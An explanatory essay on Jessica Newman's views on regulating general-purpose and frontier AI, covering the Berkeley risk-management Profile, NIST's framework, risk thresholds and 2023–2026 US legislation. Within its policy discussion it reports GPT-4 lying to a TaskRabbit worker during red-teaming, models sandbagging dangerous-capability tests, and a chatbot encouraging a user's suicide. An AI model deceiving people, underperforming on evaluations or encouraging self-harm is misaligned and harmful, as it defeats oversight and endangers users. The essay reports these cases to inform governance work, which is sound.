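# Jessica Newman's Views on Regulating General-Purpose and Frontier AI Models

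## Who Jessica Newman is and where her views are recorded

Jessica Newman studies the rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, a field known as AI governance. For several years she led the AI Security Initiative, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Much of her work there concerned general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

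*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, a joint op-ed from December 2023, is the clearest statement of her position on these models (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023). Newman and her five co-authors argue that the law should require companies training such models to follow common risk management standards, and that regulators need the authority and resources to enforce that requirement. Whether the position holds up depends on what the standards would require of developers, whether a legal duty works better than a voluntary commitment, and what the EU and the United States have enacted since.

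### Career and posts

Newman came to AI from anthropology and public policy. Her fullest biography is *Jessica Newman*, a profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Berkeley and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, where she wrote her thesis on big data and predictive health. This background shows in how she talks about AI. When the journalist Ekaterina Venkina, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked her to name the biggest threats, Newman said it was most useful to think of them as "sociotechnical risks". She said that people curate the training data and decide what to build, so anyone who looks only at the technology misses the social influences on it.

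An older profile, Stanford HAI's *Jessica Cussins Newman*, describes her as both an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and a research fellow at the Berkeley center. The AI Security Initiative began in 2019. Some of her research compares national AI strategies, as in her paper on AI principles in the United States and China. She also studies accountability, particularly how outsiders can evaluate what an organisation does when it develops or deploys AI. Her paper *Decision Points in AI Governance* uses three case studies to examine attempts to put AI principles into practice. Her views on regulation come mostly from her work on accountability.

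She has also sat on several committees that write guidance of this kind. CNAS lists an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and a working group at the engineers' association IEEE. Her OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*, also lists a group on AI incidents. She has advised the White House science office and the California legislature. This work has taught her how standards are made, but it also means she has spent years helping to develop the remedy she recommends, which could affect her judgment of how well it works.

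In 2022 Berkeley set up the AI Policy Hub, which supports graduate researchers working on AI policy. Its first class had six fellows. Newman co-directed it with Brandie Nonnecke, then head of the university's CITRIS Policy Lab. In CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, Newman described the hub's mission as building an interdisciplinary community to address policy opportunities for "safe and beneficial AI". The hub was still active in April 2025, when it hosted a symposium, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*.

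Her current titles are harder to establish because several public profiles are out of date. She was still director of the AI Security Initiative in September 2025. UC Berkeley then advertised the job in *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, which gave 17 March 2026 as the first date for reviewing applications. Nada Madkour, a frequent co-author of Newman's, now gives "Director of the AI Security Initiative" as her title on her Substack profile, *Nada Madkour*. CNAS still lists Newman as director, as does Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman*, which also still lists her as co-director of the AI Policy Hub. Nonnecke has also moved, to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke*. None of these profiles gives a newer post for Newman, so it is safest to call her the initiative's former director and leave her present role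 open.

### The record of her views

Newman has put her name to a good deal of work on general-purpose models, but she has written little of it alone.

The interview with Venkina, the earliest of the main sources, first appeared in German on 29 November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its questions are about AI in general, so it cannot show what Newman thought about models like GPT-4, but it does show that she was concerned about enforcement before the boom in such models. Asked for the biggest weaknesses in ethical standards for AI, she named two: first, the difficulty of "holding the AI developers accountable in terms of following the standards", and second, representation, especially of the Global South.

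Fourteen months later, on 26 January 2023, she published an essay under her name alone, *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Newman 2023). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary guide to managing AI risk the same day. She welcomed the guide as "an important shared starting place" and complained that companies were deploying powerful models amid a "current lack of regulation or standards". The essay is good evidence of what she valued in NIST's approach, but she does not ask Congress to make the guide compulsory, so it is weak evidence that she already wanted the approach turned into law.

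That demand appears in Newman's joint work of late 2023. She had written an essay with Ann Cleaveland that June. In November she, Anthony Barrett, Nonnecke and others published a policy brief, and the December op-ed condenses its recommendations. Barrett, a visiting scholar at the initiative who specialises in AI standards, is the op-ed's first author, and Newman is its second. Another author is Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, who has a public profile and his own views.

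Most of what followed is joint work too:

- In January 2025 eight authors, Newman second among them, updated their guidance for developers as Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*.
- In February 2025 she was the last of five authors of a paper on risks too severe to accept, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.
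- In February 2026 she was second of six on a profile for AI agents, systems that make decisions and act with some independence. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports its release.

A joint paper shows what Newman was willing to sign, but not which sentences she wrote or what she gave up to reach agreement. For example, Raman and colleagues describe how their paper on intolerable risks changed. The first draft, of November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop with people from industry, government, universities and civil society, the team widened the scope to harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic loss. The text doesn't show whether Newman had wanted the wider scope all along or was persuaded at the workshop. The team also states that the views are their own and not the university's.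 Claims from these papers should therefore be attributed to the group, although it is reasonable to suppose that Newman, as the initiative's director, did not sign recommendations she opposed.

Almost nothing in the record from 2024 to 2026 is in Newman's own voice. The one substantial exception is a sentence in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener in September 2025. Wiener had written SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Speaking in a personal capacity, Newman said that the bill, by building on companies' voluntary commitments, would "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". The bill became law on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Her sentence is evidence that she favoured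 compulsory disclosure in 2025. It doesn't show whether she thought disclosure was enough, and Wiener was unlikely to include any reservations in a release meant to collect praise for his bill.

She also spoke in public during these years. The CITRIS Policy Lab (2024) lists her as a speaker at a Berkeley technology policy summit in March 2024, and the programme of NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium* (2024) lists her on a panel about generative AI that September. Both documents include her biography but none of her remarks. No legislative testimony or long interview from the period has surfaced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, names her as a reviewer of its March 2025 draft. This is little evidence of her opinions, because the reviewers also included Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan,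 who doubts many such warnings.

### General-purpose, foundation and frontier models

Newman and her co-authors use three overlapping terms for the models they want to regulate. In the op-ed, "general-purpose AI system" is the broadest term and covers the other two. A foundation model is a "large-scale, high-capability subset or component" of such systems, and a frontier model is one of the largest and most capable.

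The word "component" matters because a model is what training produces, while a system is the whole product built around it, including an interface, filters and instructions. In the 2025 edition of their guidance, Barrett and colleagues replaced most mentions of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). They wanted to make clear that they were writing chiefly for the upstream companies that train models, and less for the downstream companies that build on them.

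The op-ed's example is GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes software code. OpenAI, the developer, trained GPT-4, and GitHub, a downstream developer, built it into Copilot. Suppose a programmer at a bank puts Copilot's suggestions into the bank's own software, and the model tends to produce code with a certain security hole. GitHub can test for the hole and filter out some of the flawed code, but it did not choose the training data and cannot easily retrain the model. Every other product built on the model may have the same hole, and the bank's customers probably don't know about any of this. This is why Newman and her co-authors care so much about which company in the chain has to look for the problem.

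The models that count as "frontier" change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the op-ed appeared but is far from one at the end of 2026. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and Raman and colleagues note that both the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold based on computing power, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. They add that computing power is only an initial measure, since other factors also affect a model's abilities and dangers.

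### Soft law, hard law and the NIST framework

Hard law creates duties that an authority can enforce. For example, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks SB 53. Soft law consists of guidance, standards and promises that a company can ignore without legal penalty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, 16 technology companies promised to define the levels at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable.

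Soft law can become hard law when a legislature adopts it. Wiener's office describes SB 53 as codifying commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. The December 2023 op-ed proposes a similar step on a larger scale, with Congress turning suitable standards into binding requirements for frontier developers. Those standards would start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

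Congress ordered the framework in 2020, and NIST produced two drafts and held three public workshops before releasing it in January 2023. Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can apply it voluntarily. NIST (2026) still prefers to work this way, and in a March 2026 presentation it championed an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards.

The framework sorts the work of managing risk into four functions, each with categories and subcategories beneath it:

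- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: its policies, its training, and who answers for which risk.
- **Map** means identifying risks in context. A company sets down what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** means testing and rating the system for qualities such as safety, security, privacy and fairness, and keeping track of risks that nobody can yet measure well.
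- **Manage** is where the company acts on the results. It can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it or accept it, and it decides whether to go ahead at all.

A company about to release a code-writing model would decide under "govern" who has the power to delay the release. Under "map," its staff would list foreseeable misuses, such as writing malicious software. Under "measure," they would hire testers to attempt those misuses. Under "manage," the person with the power to delay the release would read the results and decide whether to do so.

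Newman reads the framework as putting governance first. She wrote that technical testing is critical but works only if a robust organisational structure is already in place. She also stressed documentation, which dozens of the framework's subcategories call for and which AI companies at the time handled haphazardly. Outside auditors need such records, so following the voluntary framework could help prepare companies for mandatory scrutiny.

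Newman pointed out that NIST's framework generally prescribes no level of tolerable risk. It does advise an organisation to safely stop building or deploying a system that is already doing serious harm or could cause a catastrophe, and to resume only once the danger is under control. Each company has to judge for itself when it has reached that point. NIST wrote the framework for all kinds of AI, and Newman and her colleagues wrote their own guidance, the Berkeley Profile, to adapt it to companies that train general-purpose models.

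## What she thinks developers should do about risk

Newman wants companies to decide who is responsible for an AI system's risks before anyone starts testing it. She made this case for all kinds of AI in her January 2023 essay. Later that year, she and her colleagues produced the first Berkeley Profile, which gives detailed instructions to companies that train general-purpose models.

### Risk management for every AI system

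In Newman's description, governance includes deciding who can delay a launch, training staff, keeping an inventory of the company's AI systems, and setting up a way for outside feedback to reach the designers.

She also wants companies to look beyond harm to themselves. Under Map 1.1, a subcategory of the NIST framework, an organisation should record a system's possible effects on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet". Newman called it arguably one of the most important subcategories in the framework. Another covers the environmental impact of training and running a model. Few engineering teams could assess these effects alone, and she concluded that the work needs people from several disciplines, including some from outside the team.

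Newman also wants companies to manage the risks of systems that haven't been labelled "high risk", because a company often has to examine a system to find out how risky it is. She accepts giving lower priority to risks that are low in their setting, and higher priority to systems that deal directly with people. A small firm might still object to the paperwork. The Profile addresses this only by excluding small, narrow-purpose systems from its scope, so most of its costs fall on a few large developers.

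She wants companies to record everything from who has which role to the limits of a system's knowledge. If a company releases a model after it fails a safety test, an auditor should be able to see the result and find out who overruled it.

Newman read NIST's advice on halting dangerous projects as a warning that it may sometimes be better to stop than to try to fix the problem while work continues. The Profile is meant to make a company's decision about when to stop less arbitrary.

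### The nine minimum practices

Barrett and colleagues go through the NIST framework subcategory by subcategory and recommend nine practices as the minimum for developers. The first on their list is deciding whether to proceed, but developers actually make that decision last, because the other eight practices provide the evidence for it.

The first step is to assign responsibility. A task falls to any company that has the information and ability to do something useful about a risk, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. The rule also covers a company with the "opportunity to develop capability", so lacking biosecurity experts doesn't excuse a rich developer. In the Copilot example, OpenAI would test GPT-4 itself for a tendency to write insecure code, since GitHub cannot inspect the training data. GitHub would test how the suggestions work inside its product, ask OpenAI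 for any information it lacked, and report serious flaws back. If GitHub trained the model further on its own data, it would take on some of the developer's duties, because extra training can give a model new abilities.

This rule assigns the work to those with the relevant knowledge. It can also give two companies the same task, and each may then assume the other is doing it. The Profile reduces this risk by listing typical duties for each side, but the companies still have to agree on the details.

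The developer next has to foresee how people will use and misuse the model, including in ways the developer never intended. Barrett and colleagues suggest going through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asking, for example, how the model could affect privacy or people's livelihoods. They want lawyers, security staff and marketing people involved, along with social scientists and historians if the possible harm is large. The team should look for misuse at every major stage and return to the question at least once a year.

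The developer has to identify separately which of these uses could do severe harm. The Profile says developers should consider the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. One of its main concerns is correlated failure. If a hundred hospitals use products built on the same model, a single flaw can reach all of them at once, whereas an error in one of a hundred unrelated systems would mostly stay in one hospital. The list of severe harms also includes mass discrimination, help with weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a system.

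After considering the possible harms, the developer sets its risk-tolerance thresholds, the levels of risk at which it will not go ahead. These may be numbers or descriptions. The Profile gives the example of a threshold describing an AI agent that can cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways that nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect. A developer with this threshold would neither build nor release such an agent. Barrett and colleagues say the thresholds should reflect what society regards as unacceptable as well as how much risk the company is willing to take.

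Red teams, testers who attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, then check how close it comes to those limits. The Profile advises developers to bring in independent red teams where appropriate, and to let them test both an early version and the final one, because later training may add new problems. It repeats Anthropic's estimate that experts need to spend more than 100 hours on a single subject area. A shallow test may be worse than no test if it gives the company false confidence.

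Some risks can't be quantified. For instance, an attacker might have planted false material in the training data without leaving any sign that testers know how to measure. The Profile instructs developers to keep such risks on a register, describe them in words and return to them as methods improve. This is sensible because large organisations often manage only what they can count.

Controls are measures that reduce a risk. The most specific one in the Profile is that a developer should increase the computing power for training frontier models by no more than three times at each step, and test after every step. Other controls include releasing a model gradually, keeping it on the company's own servers, and arranging for a data centre to shut it down in an emergency. The last two stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then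 keep a copy. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers of the most capable open models to start with a restricted release and publish the weights only when they are confident the risks are under control.

The developer also reports its findings to regulators, downstream companies, users and affected communities. Its public documents may omit details that would help an attacker, especially if auditors can see those details. Finally, whoever has the authority decides whether to go ahead, both before each major investment in training and before release. The timing matters because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to release it.

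### Testing the practices on real models

Barrett and colleagues tested whether the guidance would work in practice by applying the 2023 version to four models then in use: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear where they found too little information. They explained each rating in an appendix to the Profile.

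The red-teaming of GPT-4 shows what such a rating involves. OpenAI's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, records work by an outside group, ARC Evals, now called METR. In one test, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given it the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not told it to lie.

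A rater can tell from this that outsiders tested GPT-4 and looked for deception, both of which are part of the practice. The rater also needs to know whether the testers had enough time and access, whether they tested both an early and a final version, and whether the results could have stopped the release. An Unclear rating can mean that the company's practice was poor or that the company published too little about what it did, and raters who use only public information can't tell which.

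The team acknowledged that limit, and also that it was applying the guidance from outside and after the fact, whereas a developer would use it during the work. The people who wrote the guidance also did the rating, which is another weakness. The exercise could show that the nine practices are clear enough to apply to a real model, but not that developers who follow them cause less harm.

Other groups have since graded the companies, though not against the Profile. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI scored developers' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, as reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company got 0% for a practice it never mentioned and 100% for exemplary measures. SaferAI found no company close to strong risk management, including those that advertise their concern for safety. That December, the Future of Life Institute's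 *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly found that even the best performers lacked independent oversight and credible long-term strategies for managing risk. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on the issue, and it once employed Newman. Still, both reviews suggest that large gaps remained after two years of voluntary guidance.

### Revisions, thresholds and AI agents

The Profile's January 2025 revision kept the nine practices almost word for word. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes this revision, version 1.1, as the first annual update. Most of the changes concern what developers should look for. Barrett and colleagues added material on models that manipulate people, detect when they are being tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. They also added guidance on protecting model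 weights and auditing training data, and applied the Profile to newer models in a separate document.

Sandbagging makes thresholds harder to use, because a company may believe its model is well below the limit when it is not. The Profile recommends a margin of safety. Suppose a company decides that a model must not succeed at a certain dangerous task more than half the time, and suspects that its tests could understate the model's ability by 20 percentage points. It would stop at a measured success rate of 30%. The margin is only as reliable as the company's estimate of the error, but it puts some of the burden of uncertainty on the developer.

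A month later, Raman and colleagues, including Newman, compared three kinds of threshold for deciding where the limits should lie. A limit on computing power is easy to check but gives only a first indication of danger. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. This comes closest to what the public cares about, but estimates for rare disasters rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very wide range.

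The team advises comparing each risk with a suitable base case. For the weapons example, testers could measure how much more a novice achieves with the model than with an ordinary search engine, and judge whether the increase is "minimal" or "substantial". The team wants companies, governments and outside experts to set the thresholds together, and to accept "good, not perfect" ones now instead of waiting for better data. This is reasonable where delay could be catastrophic, provided someone revises the thresholds as the data improve.

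The approach works less well for the broader social harms that the team added after its workshop. Its definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". No red team can test for that before release, and people will disagree about which changes are unwelcome. The paper recommends thresholds for some outcomes and works through cases on weapons, deceptive models and misinformation. But it does not draw explicit red lines, so developers still have to make much of the judgment about when to stop.

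Version 1.1 listed AI agents as a subject for later work, and the group's February 2026 profile covers them. PPC Land reports that the profile sorts agents into six levels, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only watches. It calls for stronger oversight of agents at the top two levels, including emergency shutdown and full logs of their activity. The profile also divides responsibility among more parties. Developers build in defences, vendors disclose their products' risks, business customers write safeguards into their contracts, and users review agents' requests for approval. This extends the earlier rule about who can act, but it places a heavy burden on users. The profile itself warns that agents may work too fast, and do too much, for people to check.

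### Informing ordinary users

Newman had already considered users in June 2023, in *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023). Cleaveland and Newman credited OpenAI for its GPT-4 system card but noted that it was 60 pages long and unlikely to be relevant to an average user. People who opened ChatGPT at the time saw three short lists, including one of limitations. It warned that the system might "occasionally" produce incorrect, harmful or biased content and knew little about events after 2021. The system card described many more risks, but few of these people would ever open it.

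Cleaveland and Newman give the example of a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. A warning that the system makes up legal citations and cannot reliably check its own answers might have helped him more than a general remark about occasional errors. Cleaveland and Newman recommend that developers give warnings people can act on, talk with users, and keep measuring whether the warnings work. They draw on research into risk communication in other fields and offer no trial with chatbots, so it is uncertain how much these measures would help.

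The Profile also has a weakness in light of the essay. Under its reporting practice, developers should inform users, among others, and model cards and system cards are suggested ways to do so. A developer could publish a long system card, claim to have followed the practice, and leave most users no better informed. The 2025 revision kept the wording. Applying the June essay's standard would mean asking developers to show that users had understood the warning.

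### Whether the approach suits companies more than the public

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues more broadly that AI risk management is on course to produce technocratic practices that fit the routines of large technology companies and their experts but do too little to reduce harm. Its criticism covers the NIST framework that Newman and her colleagues build on.

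The essay argues that a company isn't independent when it assesses its own model, because it has a commercial interest in the result. It also cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the routines that make a firm efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. The essay's other argument is that harm arises from a whole situation, so inspecting one part can't reveal it. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, though weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a company can make its model safer on every test while people are still harmed by how others use it.

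Newman has never treated risk as purely technical, and her texts on outside participation answer some of this criticism. The Profile recommends independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and ways for people to complain and obtain redress. It also wants developers to consult, among others, the workers who label training data and the artists whose work went into it. But the criticism holds for the nine minimum practices, which include much less outside participation. They mention "engagement" with outsiders as part of reporting, and independent auditing as one example of a control. A company could meet most of the minimum with its own staff, and its own managers would still decide whether to go ahead.

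The Knight essay is less persuasive if it means that developers should have a smaller role. Only the developer can examine the training data or test a model before anyone else has it, and the essay accepts that developers' expertise is necessary. It objects to leaving them to work alone. The Profile could answer much of that objection by moving outside review into the minimum, so that the company tests the model and someone independent judges whether the testing was good enough.

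A case from the June 2023 essay shows where each approach is useful. A Belgian man took his own life after long conversations in which a chatbot on an app called Chai encouraged him to do so. The app used an open-source model built on GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. Tests of the model might have revealed a tendency to encourage self-harm, but only the company running the app could have watched for users in distress and stepped in. Newman's rule would make that company responsible for doing so. The Knight essay likewise argues that those who deploy a system should answer for the risks of its use. The Profile, however, says much less about how to run a companion app than about how to train a model.

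Newman's group has since accepted part of the criticism. According to PPC Land, the group acknowledges in its 2026 profile that existing frameworks focus mostly on models, which may not be enough for agents that use tools, act in the outside world and work with other agents. It also concedes that competition and the pursuit of profit may lead some companies to neglect risk management, however good the guidance is.

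## Why she wants these duties made law

A developer that follows the Profile pays for months of testing and may have to give up a product, while a competitor that ignores it saves the money. Newman and her co-authors argued in their December 2023 op-ed that companies should not be free to choose whether to follow it.

### The case against relying on promises

By late 2023 the leading companies were already testing their models with red teams and making public safety commitments. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this but object that each company has its own approach, which leads to competing ideas of what counts as a risk, and that company practices don't always have a clear basis in established risk management. If one company tests a new model mainly for help with weapons and another tests mainly for offensive language, both can say they tested for safety, but a regulator can't compare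 the results.

Their other objection drew on events at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Barrett and colleagues wrote that the upheaval underscored "the fragility of any voluntary commitments that depend upon executive buy-in". Whoever was right in that dispute, a promise made by a company's leaders can lapse when they leave or change their minds, and nobody outside can hold the company to it. The op-ed doesn't identify any commitment that OpenAI dropped as a result of the upheaval, so the episode only illustrates the argument.

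In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025, but outsiders could not read about its testing until the company published a model card about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental, and no authority could have made it publish sooner.

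Companies' promises in Seoul in 2024 had a similar result. Several companies published safety frameworks, but these scored poorly in SaferAI's 2025 review, which shows that companies can publish the promised document without doing much of what the promise was meant to achieve.

Hendrycks, who co-wrote the op-ed, went further in November 2026, when he signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The accusation comes from the company's declared critics, so it is weaker evidence than the Google case. It also does not show what Newman herself thinks of Anthropic.

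### The three demands

The op-ed makes three demands:

1. Standards bodies and governments should develop further standards for general-purpose and foundation models, including evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk.
2. The law should make those standards mandatory for developers.
3. Regulators should have enough authority and resources to enforce them.

A law needs standards to define what it requires, and mandatory standards are not much better than promises unless they are enforced. Newman and her co-authors offer the Profile as a contribution to setting standards and describe it as "one small part" of what is needed.

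The policy brief that Newman, Barrett and Nonnecke published a month earlier is stricter in two respects. It asks policymakers in the United States and the EU to ensure "sufficient prerelease evaluations" for risks of severe harm, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*. In the op-ed, evaluation is only one part of the standards, so a developer might satisfy a loosely written standard by testing after release. The brief also asks for penalties, which the op-ed doesn't mention. The op-ed adds a call for resources, which matter just as much, because an agency that can fine a company still needs staff who can tell whether the company's tests were any good.

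Barrett and colleagues cite two Senate bills as examples of a "standards-based" approach, but neither would have met their demands. The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act would have required federal agencies to use the NIST framework, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023). It might have influenced developers that sold to the government, but it would have put no general duty on them. AIP's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

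The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act was more ambitious. Under what appears to be its original text (U.S. Congress, 2024), the commerce secretary would issue testing standards for "critical-impact" AI systems, and organisations deploying those systems would certify their own compliance. The secretary could fine violators up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and could bar deliberate violators from deploying such systems. A company that supplied the underlying system would have to tell the deployer about the system's training data and known risks. The bill therefore placed the heaviest duties on the organisation using a system, whereas the op-ed proposes placing them on the company that trained the model.

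A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full chamber on 18 December 2024. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* records no vote after that, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Newman's call for binding rules in a December 2023 op-ed is better described as a firmer version of her earlier view than as a change of mind. She had raised the problem of accountability in 2021, and her January 2023 essay welcoming NIST's voluntary framework also complained about the lack of regulation. GPT-4 and the crisis at OpenAI both came between the essay and the op-ed. They may have prompted the firmer demand, but so may her five co-authors.

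### Regulating models, uses or companies

The op-ed argues for binding developers because they should answer for "the risks they are best positioned to understand and address". Many people who want AI regulated would put the main duties elsewhere. Two papers make that case well, though both address the general question rather than Newman's work.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that the law should mostly regulate what people do with AI. They begin with older systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications or ranking job candidates. These systems all help make decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and explanation suit most of them. A general-purpose model can rank candidates, but it can also draft a contract or write a children's story. The dangers of these uses, which include discrimination,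 invented legal citations and unsuitable content, have little in common. The uses share the model's technical properties, such as its size, but these are a poor guide to any of the dangers. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model properly before release. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring system against loans with known outcomes, and another can repeat the check, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Testers give it questions that may not resemble real use, and a customer can then change its behaviour with further training or just different instructions. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess a model for critical harms before release. The criticism applies equally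 to the prerelease evaluations in Newman's policy brief.

Companies may also avoid a rule that singles out one technology by switching to another. EU law on genetically modified crops covered those altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. This produced similar crops that the law did not cover, by methods that may be no safer. A limit on the computing power used in training could likewise encourage developers to achieve the same abilities in other ways.

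But Wang and colleagues accept rules for the technology itself when three conditions hold: rules about use would be impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. One of their examples is help with biological weapons, since punishing someone after a pandemic has started is too late. They also say developers should not escape responsibility for harm further down the chain, because there are few of them and they keep control of the core components.

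With that exception, the disagreement is mostly about ordinary harms. The op-ed's list of risks includes privacy leaks, misinformation and job automation as well as threats to safety. When an employer uses a chatbot to reject applicants unfairly, Wang and colleagues have the better case, since the developer can't know how much weight the employer will give to the answers. The op-ed's approach works better for the Copilot security hole. The harm is not catastrophic, but the developer can fix the hole once for every product, while a rule about use would leave each bank and hospital to find it separately.

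Ball and Ramakrishnan take a position closer to Newman's in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They too want the law to cover the companies that build frontier models, but they would identify those companies by a feature of the business, such as annual spending on AI research, rather than a feature of the model. Ball later worked at the White House science office and has since joined OpenAI, so he now has a stake in how these companies are regulated.

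They mainly object to the computing threshold. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure meant to cover the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it spent time reasoning before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a training run that failed, and a law would have to specify whether that computing counts. If states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

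Some dangers also lie in the company rather than in any model. An employee could sabotage a safety system, or a thief could steal the methods behind the next model. Testing the current model would not reveal either problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to finance and insurance, where American regulators often supervise the whole firm because its products change quickly.

Newman could accept most of this. The op-ed sets no computing threshold, and her group wrote in 2025 that computing power is only an initial measure of danger. Several of the nine practices, such as deciding who is responsible for a risk and who can stop a release, are duties of an organisation anyway. A spending test could determine which companies the law covers, and the standards could determine what those companies must do. But a small firm could cheaply train a powerful model with published weights to do something dangerous,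 and spend too little to be covered. A law that relied on spending would need another test for such firms.

### US law in December 2026

Congress has not met any of the three demands, but some states have met parts of them.

California's SB 53 is the most important of the state laws. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), which Newman's frequent co-author Madkour helped write, describes the reasoning behind this. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own risk management and disclose what supports it, while government bodies check their claims.

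SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory and lets the attorney general enforce it, which partly meets the second and third demands and is a real improvement on a promise. It requires a safety report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's in 2025 could now lead to a penalty, unless the company showed that the release was only for testing. But the law does little for the first demand, because a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

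The idea of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that companies publish information "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". Newman reviewed a draft of that report, but this doesn't mean she agreed to put disclosure before binding safety standards.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends that order. It argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. The argument has some merit. A standard written for GPT-4 would have been of little use for agents that act with some independence, and Newman's own group has had to revise its guidance repeatedly. However, this is a better argument for updating standards than for leaving them optional. The 2023 accountability bill would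 have required the commerce secretary to seek comments on each standard and update it at least once every two years. That is slow for AI, but a law could set a shorter interval.

Illinois has added outside checks through SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on the laws of California and New York. The Profile's minimum practices mention independent auditing only as an example of a control, so on this point the law requires more than Newman's group did. But unless auditors apply common standards, two companies can both pass while accepting very different levels of risk.

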